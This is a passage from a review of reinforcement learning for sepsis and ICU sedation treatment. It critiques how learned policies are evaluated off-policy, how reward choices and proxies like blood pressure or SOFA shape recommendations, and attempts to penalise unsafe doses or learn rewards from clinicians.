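Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. They attributed this to the weights. A patient who dies despite good care counts against the doctors but drops out of a policy's score if the policy would have treated her differently. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

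Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for never treating covers only the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They wrote that if the bias were strong, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment. They added that when a policy and a doctor disagree, the records contain little evidence of which was right.

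The reply explains the odd result but doesn't rule out a similar bias in the AI Clinician's own score. Patients whose treatment matched the system's advice could be healthier than others in the same state, even if they received vasopressors. But Jeter and colleagues are wrong to suggest that the system learned to avoid hard cases during training. Its designers computed each policy from a table of transitions, without using these weights. The bias could enter later, when the team chose among 500 candidate policies by their estimated value.

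Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, 40% of whom died. Their version had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours, it recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues called this example cherry-picked. They also objected that the recreation used a different model and only a small part of their dataset, so it can't show how the original would have treated that patient.

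Gottesman and colleagues, however, saw a similar pattern in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the algorithm had no data on what happened without treatment, it estimated that rarely tried options would be better.

Their policies were also unstable. When they regrouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, only 26% of the recommended treatments matched those from the first run. With 200 states, 14% matched. A high score for one version is weak support for its advice if an equally reasonable version would usually recommend different treatments.

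### Scoring a policy by its own reward

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's return can't show whether the reward was a good one, because the return is calculated from that same reward. If the reward is for reaching a blood pressure target, the toxic drug from the earlier example scores higher than no drug, even though more patients die on it.

Policy values under different rewards also can't be compared. Doctors' treatment of sepsis has a value of 51.9 in Shirali and colleagues' study, where survival earns 100 points, and 13.19 under Wang, Zhao and colleagues' reward, which combines SOFA, lactate and survival. Luo and colleagues report a value of −4.39 under a reward based on the early-warning score NEWS2. We can't tell from these differences which doctors were better. A policy with a value of 60 under one reward may also be worse than a policy with a value of 20 under another.

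To compare rewards, researchers have to train a policy on each and judge all the policies by the same outcome, such as survival. If that outcome is the one that matters to patients, this avoids the circularity of judging a policy by the reward it was trained on, but the problems with importance weights remain.

### When random doses beat the doctors

In 2024, Luo and colleagues tested how far the result of an evaluation depends on the reward and the measure. They compared ten policies for sepsis:

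- five deliberately naive ones, which included random doses, no drugs and maximum doses
- a neural network trained to imitate doctors
- four reinforcement-learning algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and three methods designed to avoid treatments that are rare in the data (CQL, IQL and BCQ)

They used nine measures. Four measured how closely a policy matched the doctors' doses, and five were off-policy estimates (weighted importance sampling, three variants of it and a doubly robust estimate). They applied these to the whole test set and to 12 subgroups, which they defined mainly by how quickly patients' NEWS2 scores changed. The three rewards were the AI Clinician's ±100, Raghu and colleagues' SOFA and lactate reward, and the NEWS2 reward. With ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds, they ran 17,550 evaluations.

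The table shows two of the off-policy estimates for the whole test set under the NEWS2 reward. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Naive policy labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
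| Alternating doses | −4.58 | −0.54 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The doctors' actual return was −4.39, so weighted importance sampling ranks random doses above the doctors. The doubly robust estimate ranks every policy above the doctors, and giving everyone the maximum dose comes second. Since nobody believes maximum doses for every patient would be good care, the estimates, the reward, or both must be wrong.

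The reward is part of the problem. At each step it subtracts the patient's NEWS2 score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and it subtracts one more point if the patient dies. Without discounting, a patient who spends two steps at 0.5 and then dies has a return of −2, while one who survives after 18 steps at 0.3 has a return of −5.4. An early death can therefore score better than a slow recovery, and an evaluation that relies heavily on short stays may make this worse.

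The rankings changed with the reward. Under the AI Clinician's reward, the reinforcement-learning policies generally beat the naive ones, and CQL came first most often. Under the SOFA and lactate reward, imitating doctors came first more often than any reinforcement-learning policy. Luo and colleagues also adjusted their model of the doctors' choices to make its probabilities better match how often doctors made each choice, but some naive policies still scored above the doctors under every reward.

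They trace part of the trouble to the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices, which tended to be least accurate when they were small. If doctors chose a treatment 5% of the time and the model's estimate is 1%, that step's factor is five times too large. Three such errors in one stay make the patient's weight 125 times too large. The adjustment made some of the extreme weights even larger.

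One reinforcement learning algorithm, CQL, did beat the policy that imitated doctors on nearly every measure among patients whose NEWS2 scores improved quickly but unevenly. The four algorithms date from 2015 to 2022, and newer ones may learn better policies. But a better algorithm can't fix an evaluation that scores random doses above doctors' doses, so Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies in every study as a check.

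### Do patients treated as the policy advises die less often?

A simpler test is **agreement analysis**, which compares mortality among patients whose treatment was close to the policy's advice with mortality among the rest. In the AI Clinician study, mortality was lowest when the actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the difference grew in either direction.

Severity can produce the same pattern. The 2,000 invented patients show how badly the comparison can mislead.

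| Policy | Deaths if everyone followed it | Deaths among patients treated as advised | Deaths among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 450 (22.5%) | 325 of 900 (36%) | 190 of 1,100 (17%) |
| Treat nobody | 600 (30%) | 190 of 1,100 (17%) | 325 of 900 (36%) |

The "treat nobody" policy looks better in this analysis, even though it would result in 150 more deaths. Patients whose treatment matched it did well because most of them were only mildly ill. Comparing patients of equal severity reverses the result, but this comparison is possible only if the records include severity.

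Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended dose for their learned policy, for random treatment and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most recorded doses are small, so all but the highest of the usual dose levels lie close to zero on the graph. The difference between the actual and recommended dose is therefore nearly the same as the actual dose, and the graph mostly shows that patients on high doses die more often, whatever the policy recommends.

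Jeter and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician's curves also differed between its two databases. In the training data, mortality nearly doubled when patients got 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended. In the second database, mortality did not visibly change with the same shortfall. A real effect of fluid would be unlikely to disappear in other hospitals, so at least one of the curves probably reflects which patients got less fluid.

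### Testing on simulated patients

A simulator avoids the shortage of matching patients, because designers can run any policy on it as often as they like. But most simulators of septic patients are built from the same records, so they can mislead, especially about rare treatments. If 80% of patients in some state would survive with a treatment and only five received it, there is a 33% chance that all five lived. If they did, a simulator that copies these results will show every such patient surviving with the treatment, and a policy trained in it will recommend that treatment every time.

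Komorowski and colleagues tested the patient model behind the AI Clinician by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own treatment. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay was also close. This check is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't test what would happen under a different policy. A simulator built from the 2,000 invented patients that left out their severity would predict deaths under the doctors' own decisions exactly, but its predictions would be badly wrong if the treatment were withheld.

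*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer simulator that combines simplified equations for how the body changes over time with a neural network that learns what the equations miss. It can calculate a patient's condition after any interval, so a policy can choose when to make its next decision as well as which treatment to give. The team trained a separate model for each patient and tested some policies on patients whose models they had not used in training.

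For sepsis, MedGym's reward combines a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for vasopressor use. Lactate is a separate safety measure, so it can reveal when a policy improves SOFA while lactate rises. This makes the evaluation less circular, but both measures are proxies for survival. Each patient's records show only how she responded to the treatments she received. Her simulated response to any other treatment depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation, so a good result in MedGym is a reason to study a policy further rather than to use it.

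### The vasopressin study

The most extensive test on real patients' records comes from *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). Their policy chooses each hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient with septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

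| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock to start | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA at start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at start, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The reward combined in-hospital death with changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. The rule scored an estimated 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a smaller group from the original Californian hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

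Some of this advantage may be circular. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can give less norepinephrine. If the reward favored lower norepinephrine doses, as seems likely, vasopressin could improve two parts of it without helping the patient recover. It could also lower the original SOFA score, which doesn't count vasopressin. The drug 546C88 had similar effects on blood pressure and norepinephrine, but more patients died. Kalimouttou and colleagues partly address this concern by scoring each component separately, and the rule scored better on all five, including death.

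Hourly decisions also make matching harder. If doctors agreed with the rule in 95% of hours, only about 1 in 470 stays would match it for the full 120 hours.

An agreement analysis that adjusts for recorded differences between patients is more persuasive. In hours when doctors acted as the rule advised, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If this reduction applied to the whole stay and were entirely due to treatment, it would lower a 41% risk of death to about 36%.

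Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the result away, an unrecorded factor would have to change the likelihood of both following the rule and dying about 1.46-fold. A change of about 1.27-fold in each would be enough to bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1, meaning no effect. Differences between intensive-care patients can easily be that large. The data did not include the source of the infection or the time until doctors controlled it.

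The association also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. A benefit that depends on particular reward weights needs confirmation before clinicians rely on it to treat patients.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials compared vasopressin with norepinephrine and did not test the study's rule for when to start it, so they don't refute the study. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement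 learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. The headline overstates the evidence, because the study found an association and did not change anyone's treatment.

### From records to the bedside

A policy that works in one setting may fail in another. When the AI Clinician's designers moved to their second database, one obstacle was its more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They excluded any hospital whose data they doubted, so their test provides little evidence of how the system would perform in those hospitals.

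In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) evaluated the AI Clinician on emergency department patients, because important decisions about sepsis often come before intensive care. They questioned whether emergency departments collect enough data for the model, which needs 48 variables to assign a patient to a state. If many are missing, it may group the patient with others who are quite different.

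Only a prospective study can show what happens when doctors receive a policy's advice. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reports that the system's designers planned a trial in British hospitals. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers plan to use the OVISS model in real clinical settings. These plans are not evidence that either system helps patients.

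A randomised trial of the OVISS rule looks feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group. They would probably need more, because doctors in the comparison group would sometimes do what the rule advises anyway, and because confounding may have exaggerated the estimated benefit.

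## What policies trained on narrow rewards recommend

Researchers can use past patient records to test how a policy's recommendations change when the reward changes but the data stay the same, although the records can't show whether the policy would help patients. They have done this for sedation and sepsis. The patients' treatment was already over, so even the worst recommendations harmed no one.

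### Pain relief with and without survival

Patients in intensive care often get opioids for pain and sedatives such as propofol. Too little leaves them in pain, and too much can be life-threatening. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) point out that earlier learned policies for these drugs were trained with rewards that did not include survival. One of them learned only from patients who were successfully discharged.

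Romero-Hernández and Camara used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. Every hour, their policies set four doses: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines (another class of sedative) and the sedative dexmedetomidine. In a stay of T hours, the reward for each hour is

r = −w₁ × (1/T) × (pain score / highest possible score) − w₂ × [last hour, and the patient died]

The bracket equals 1 in the last hour of the stay if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by T makes the pain terms add up to the average pain over the stay, so without discounting, a short stay scores no better than a long one with the same average pain.

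They trained one policy with w₂ = 0, so that only pain counted, and another with w₂ ten times w₁. Under the second weighting, a death outweighs any possible pain relief for a single patient, but the joint reward still allows a trade across many patients. If pain is scored from 0 to 10, lowering everyone's average pain by two points counts as much as preventing two deaths per 100 patients. Discounting gives pain more weight. With their hourly discount factor of 0.99, a death at the end of a week-long stay has only about four times the weight of pain when measured from the first hour, so the same relief counts as much as preventing about five deaths per 100.

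Training also penalised both policies for straying from the doctors' doses. To compare the policies, Romero-Hernández and Camara gave each of roughly 9,400 test stays an agreement score, which falls as the policy's doses get further from the doctors' doses. They then calculated rank correlations (rho), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| | Pain-only policy | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
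| Correlation of agreement with death | 0.119 | −0.316 |
| Correlation of agreement with total pain | Negative | More strongly negative |
| Opioid advice as other illnesses increase | Higher doses | Lower doses |
| Propofol advice as other illnesses increase | Lower doses | More sustained use |

Patients died more often when their doctors dosed like the pain-only policy, and less often when their doctors dosed like the joint policy. The two policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For one patient with a very high score on the Elixhauser index, a measure of such illnesses, the joint policy tended to recommend less opioid than either the doctors or the pain-only policy, which fits guidelines for fragile patients. Neither policy's inputs included diagnoses, so their recommendations must have reflected signs of these illnesses in the patient's measurements and earlier doses.

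A plausible explanation is that the pain-only reward counts pain relief but not death. An opioid relieves pain within the hour, but if it harms a frail patient, she may die weeks later.

However, both correlations could be due to the patients' illnesses rather than their dosing, a common weakness of agreement analysis. The doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy in patients with more illnesses and closer to the joint policy in patients with fewer, and patients with many illnesses die more often whatever drugs they get. Agreement with the joint policy also had the stronger association with low pain. If agreement measured good dosing, the opposite would be more likely, since the pain-only policy was trained only to reduce pain.

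Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and the effects modest. They say that the correlations don't establish causation, and that confounding by indication, selection bias and poor past practice could affect them. The study is good evidence that the two policies treat the frailest patients differently, but not that following the pain-only policy's advice would cause deaths.

### Adding a blood pressure target

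*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) added a proxy to a survival reward. The study copied most of the AI Clinician's design, including its final reward of ±100, and used 20,496 stays from MIMIC-III. The second version of its reward also subtracts one point at each four-hour step for every mmHg of mean arterial pressure below 65. Each step at 55 mmHg therefore subtracts 10 points, as much as a fall of five percentage points in the patient's chance of survival.

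The table shows some of the recommendations for test patients with low blood pressure.

| Recommendation | Survival reward | Survival and pressure reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fluids | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08–0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20–0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor, over 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The pressure target shifted the advice away from fluids and towards high doses of vasopressor. The doctors had given these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time. The reward also penalises a pressure of 60 mmHg in an older patient, although current guidelines accept that pressure.

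Drudi and colleagues conclude that the target led to a better policy and that aggressive vasopressor doses may be desirable. Their evidence is that the lower confidence bound on the policy's estimated value rose from 86.01 to 88.64, despite the extra penalties. They attribute the improvement to more frequent feedback.

That explanation doesn't fit their method. Like the AI Clinician's designers, they computed the best policy from a table of transitions, so a late reward was no obstacle. According to that table, no policy can earn more survival reward than the one trained on survival alone, and the pressure penalty can only lower a score. The higher bound must therefore come from the evaluation, either because the off-policy estimate disagrees with the table or because the confidence interval is narrower. The difference is also small, equivalent to 1.3 percentage points of survival. The trial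 of 546C88 is a reason not to assume that reaching a blood pressure target helps.

### How much advice changes for other reasons

A change in a policy's recommendations is hard to attribute to the reward without knowing how much those recommendations vary for other reasons. Lu, Shahn and colleagues measured this variation for sepsis treatment in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020). They trained a deep Q-network on hourly data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, using the same reward as Peng and colleagues, the fall in the predicted log-odds of death. They then varied one design choice at a time and compared how often the resulting policies recommended each dose.

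| Change to the design | Change in the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave earlier treatment out of the patient's state | A vasopressor at every step, and more high doses of both treatments |
| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward long-term survival and final SOFA score | More high fluid doses, with the maximum dose 40% of the time in one version |
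| Summarise the patient's history with a similar network | More frequent fluids |
| Start training from different random numbers | Different vasopressor doses, with similar estimated values |

The effect of random numbers is the most worrying. Policies trained on the same patients, with the same reward and method, gave different advice, and their estimated values offered no basis for choosing between them.

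Lu and colleagues have a good explanation for the effect of leaving out earlier treatment. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid are at risk of fluid in the lungs, so doctors give them less, and they tend to do worse. If the state doesn't include the earlier fluid, the algorithm compares them with patients who had little fluid before and are getting more now, which makes extra fluid look better than it is. Missing data on severity also causes confounding, but it usually makes treatment look worse than it is. All three of the earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis that they reviewed left out past treatment.

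The long-term reward made the advice more aggressive, which complicates the lesson from the sedation study. Rewarding a later outcome doesn't reliably make a policy more cautious. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Lu and colleagues trained the long-term versions for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000. They also had to choose among those versions by the network's own Q values, because their usual off-policy estimate was not feasible.

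These results also weaken the comparison between the two sedation policies. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe a single policy for each reward, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training. They could check this by training ten policies on each reward. If every joint policy recommended less opioid for frail patients than every pain-only policy, chance would be an unlikely explanation. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses the same algorithm and settings for each reward it compares, which is a necessary first step toward isolating the reward's effect.

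Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that testing different rewards should be a main analysis. In Zhao's view, if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the goal was poorly specified. That conclusion doesn't follow when changing only the random seed alters the policy just as much, because the data may instead be too limited to identify one best policy under any reward.

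Lu and colleagues suggest looking for advice that stays the same across many designs, then asking clinicians and epidemiologists to examine it. Roggeveen and colleagues found some agreement of this kind among the ventilator models that still performed well when the reward weights changed. These models consistently estimated that doctors had the most room for improvement when patients were on low oxygen and low PEEP settings. But they were all trained on the same records, so they could share a bias.

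### Penalising named hazards

A designer can also use the reward to discourage specific dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included safety engineers and Komorowski, the AI Clinician's lead designer. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, two involving too little treatment and two too much. In the table, central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to the amount of fluid in the circulation.

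| Situation | Decision defined as unsafe | How often doctors did this |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluids | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

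Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the training data had made one of these decisions, and retrained the system. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

Across 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations, and the version retrained with a penalty made 18,929. That is 12% fewer than the doctors, but only 5.7% fewer than the original system.

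One possible reason is that a penalty only lowers a treatment's estimated value. Thirty points are worth 15 percentage points of survival, so the policy will still choose an unsafe treatment if its estimated value before the penalty exceeds that of every alternative by more than that amount. For this reason, Zhao warns against relying on large negative rewards and recommends excluding unacceptable treatments outright. Another possible reason is that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a patient group. If the retrained version kept the original 750 groups, one group could include patients with blood pressures of 50 and 60 mmHg, and a dose that is unsafe for one may be acceptable for the other. A rule that checks each patient's blood pressure before showing a recommendation would avoid both problems.

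Festor and colleagues write that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, which they partly attribute to the penalties. But these estimates are hard to believe. The doctors' estimated value was 0, which on the original scale without discounting means that half the patients died. In the AI Clinician's training data, about 81% of patients were alive at 90 days. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The count of unsafe recommendations is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened to patients.

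### Can a list of hazards be enough?

Some decisions on the list may not have been mistakes. When doctors left very low blood pressure untreated, those patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In other cases, doctors had probably stopped treatment because the patient was dying. Festor and colleagues also note that patients with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. A strict ban would rule out correct treatment for them unless a doctor could override it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which reports an experiment on how clinicians respond to safe and unsafe AI advice, acknowledges that critics could call such definitions subjective, because nobody knows the right treatment for each patient with sepsis.

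The thresholds leave gaps as well. In a patient with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg, giving 20 mL of fluid an hour without a vasopressor is unsafe by the first definition, but giving 21 mL is not. A tiny dose of vasopressor also avoids the penalty, whether or not it raises the pressure enough. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors, which Festor and colleagues suggest was an attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. They may be right, but a policy that did just enough to avoid the penalty would show the same change.

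The four definitions omit other hazards altogether. One that Festor and colleagues mention is giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, point out that sepsis algorithms consider only the patient's current state when recommending a vasopressor dose. An algorithm could therefore recommend a high dose at one step and none at the next. None of the definitions compares a dose with the previous one, so they would not flag a change for being abrupt.

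Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. The University of York's blog post about the project, *Rewards and reprimands*, compares it to teaching a self-driving car to avoid certain behaviours, which makes the car safer but not safe in every situation. A list can prevent errors that clinicians think of in advance, but it could not have included the harm from a treatment like 546C88, because that harm was unknown before the trial.

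### Why a recommendation is harmful

A harmful recommendation can come from a wrong reward, too little data or confounding. More records of the same kind would correct only errors caused by too little data.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, looked for surprising recommendations, and compared them with the patients' clinical notes. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. She was awake and breathing without a ventilator, and her doctors were removing excess fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

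Much of this advice comes from a small sample in the training data rather than from the survival reward. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only six times for patients in her group, and all six survived. They had given the most common treatment, very little fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving as a group.

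The policy often recommended treatments that doctors rarely chose. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 times for their usual treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87.

A second patient had advanced lung cancer, which the system's data did not include. He died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, but he survived in all five simulated stays under the policy. Ji and colleagues suggest that missing diagnoses like this one could cause confounding. They also question the reward, because his doctors may have been aiming for comfort while the algorithm was still maximising survival.

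They found another cause in how the designers had prepared the data. Each record stops after at most 20 steps, and the final reward comes at that point, as if the patient had just left intensive care. The patient model therefore predicted discharge too early for many patients. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Ji and colleagues showed that too many simulated stays were very short, even though the average length was about right, as Komorowski and colleagues had found.

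The studies differ in which causes they can identify.

| Study | Wrong reward | Too little data | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Hernández and Camara | Suggests that the reward changes the advice, not which advice is better | Cannot tell | Cannot rule it out |
| Drudi and colleagues | Shows a shift towards vasopressors, not whether it is harmful | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Lu and colleagues | Shows that the advice depends on the reward | Suggests it, because random numbers change the policy | Suggests it, because the sickest patients get too little |
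| Festor and colleagues | Finds unsafe advice, but not its cause | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Ji and colleagues | Raises it for one dying patient | Shows it by counting cases | Suggests it from missing diagnoses |

The evidence for confounding in Lu and colleagues' study comes from comparing patients by severity. Their policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores below 5. For the sickest patients, doctors commonly gave maximum doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely recommended them, as expected with confounding by indication.

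Researchers could test whether the reward is at fault by using a simulator in which they know the true effect of every treatment. They could give the algorithm unlimited simulated patients and all the information that affects treatment and outcome, which would remove the shortage of data and the confounding. If a policy trained only on pain still gave frail patients dangerous doses of opioids, and a policy trained on pain and survival did not, the reward would be the cause. This would establish the mechanism only for simulated patients, but none of the studies based on patient records can isolate the reward's effect even to that extent.

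## Learning the reward from clinicians, notes and language models

Most designers of the rewards described so far picked the measurements and weights themselves, often without a good reason for the numbers. Other researchers have tried to learn the reward from the treatments clinicians gave, from what clinicians wrote about patients afterwards, or from a language model's general medical knowledge. All of these are proxies for what is good for the patient, so they can fail just as SOFA or blood pressure can.

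### Inferring the goal from clinicians' choices

**Inverse reinforcement learning** looks for a reward under which recorded decisions are the best choices. In a 2019 study, Yu, Liu and Zhao applied it to clinicians' decisions about mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing.

A common version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurements with unknown weights, and that clinicians usually choose the best treatment but sometimes don't. It gives the probability that a clinician chooses treatment a in state s as

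P(a | s) = exp[β Q(s, a)] / Σ exp[β Q(s, a′)]

The sum runs over all available treatments a′. Q is computed from the candidate weights, and β measures how reliably clinicians choose the treatment with the highest Q. The algorithm searches for weights that make the recorded choices likely.

Suppose doctors in some state choose a vasopressor 80% of the time and fluid 20%. Under the formula, β times the difference in Q must then equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. A difference of 1.39 with a β of 1 fits as well as a difference of 13.9 with a β of 0.1, so the records don't show whether the doctors have weak preferences and make few mistakes or have strong preferences and make many.

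This ambiguity can't be fully removed. A reward of zero everywhere makes every decision optimal, so it is consistent with any records. Adding potential-based step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, so infinitely many rewards explain the same choices. Other rewards can fit the same choices but favor different policies. Doctors who give norepinephrine when blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg may value the pressure itself, or they may value survival and believe that pressure improves it. Both goals lead to the same prescriptions, but they lead to opposite advice about 546C88, the drug that kept blood pressure on target while more patients died.

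The assumption that clinicians act nearly optimally is also doubtful. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* notes that it often fails because clinicians' expertise varies, hospitals follow their own protocols and patients differ. Random mistakes tend to average out, but the algorithm uses clinicians' habits as a proxy for the goal, so it learns the mistakes they share as part of that goal. Before the ARDS Network trial, for example, it would probably have inferred a reward that favoured large breaths on the ventilator.

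Inverse reinforcement learning is most useful when doctors have the right goals but pursue them inconsistently. If doctors always chose the best treatment, a program that imitated them would be enough.

### A sepsis reward learned from practice

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined doctors' choices with measurements linked to death. They used hourly records of 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, 14.5% of whom died, and the usual 25 treatments.

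Yu and Huang's reward is a weighted sum of changes in up to six measurements, each passed through the tanh function. Four came from the criteria for diagnosing sepsis and septic shock: SOFA, a shorter bedside version called quick SOFA, mean arterial pressure and lactate. Yu and Huang warn that these four reflect short-term effects and may not track mortality. They therefore used a tree-based model to find the measurements that mattered most for mortality, which were the oxygen pressure in the blood and the prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). The algorithm learned a policy while adjusting the weights by inverse reinforcement learning.

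| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' own treatment | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang take the 11.3% as confirmation that oxygen and clotting time are important, but the pattern is erratic. Neither pair of measurements in that reward did better than the doctors by itself, and adding SOFA to all four made the result worse. The mortality estimates are also indirect, because the team read them off a curve based on past patients, as in medDreamer. They appear to have used one curve for all seven rewards, although returns under different rewards aren't on the same scale.

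The learned policies also recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than doctors gave. Yu and Huang suggest that the policies account for the patient's state more fully and recommend drugs only when necessary. However, if the doctors' choices had been optimal under the inferred reward, the best policy should have resembled them. The large gap suggests that the reward doesn't explain what doctors did, or that the algorithm estimated the policy badly. Yu and Huang don't report the learned weights, so readers can't see which goals the method attributed to the doctors.

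### Keeping only rewards that researchers can check

In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning* (2020), Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez proposed the more cautious approach of looking for a set of **admissible rewards** instead of a single reward. These rewards must lead to policies whose performance does not deviate too far from that of past behaviour, and which researchers can evaluate with high confidence from the records. They tried the method on artificial problems, then used it to design a reward for weaning patients from ventilators, where the reward has to combine several clinical objectives.

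For example, a designer might reward time off the ventilator and penalise having to put the breathing tube back. With a small weight on time off the ventilator, the policy may match doctors' decisions often enough to give an effective sample size of 600 patients. With a larger weight, it might be 150. With a very large weight, the policy removes the tube at the first opportunity, which doctors rarely did, so the effective sample size might be only eight. The designer can discard the third weighting, but clinicians still have to choose between the other two.

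This method uses similarity to past practice as its proxy. Prasad and colleagues say their two conditions ensure they don't propose unreasonable policies, but this depends on past practice having been reasonable. The conditions can also exclude a reward that leads to better treatment if too few patients in the records received that treatment.

### Grading the discharge summary

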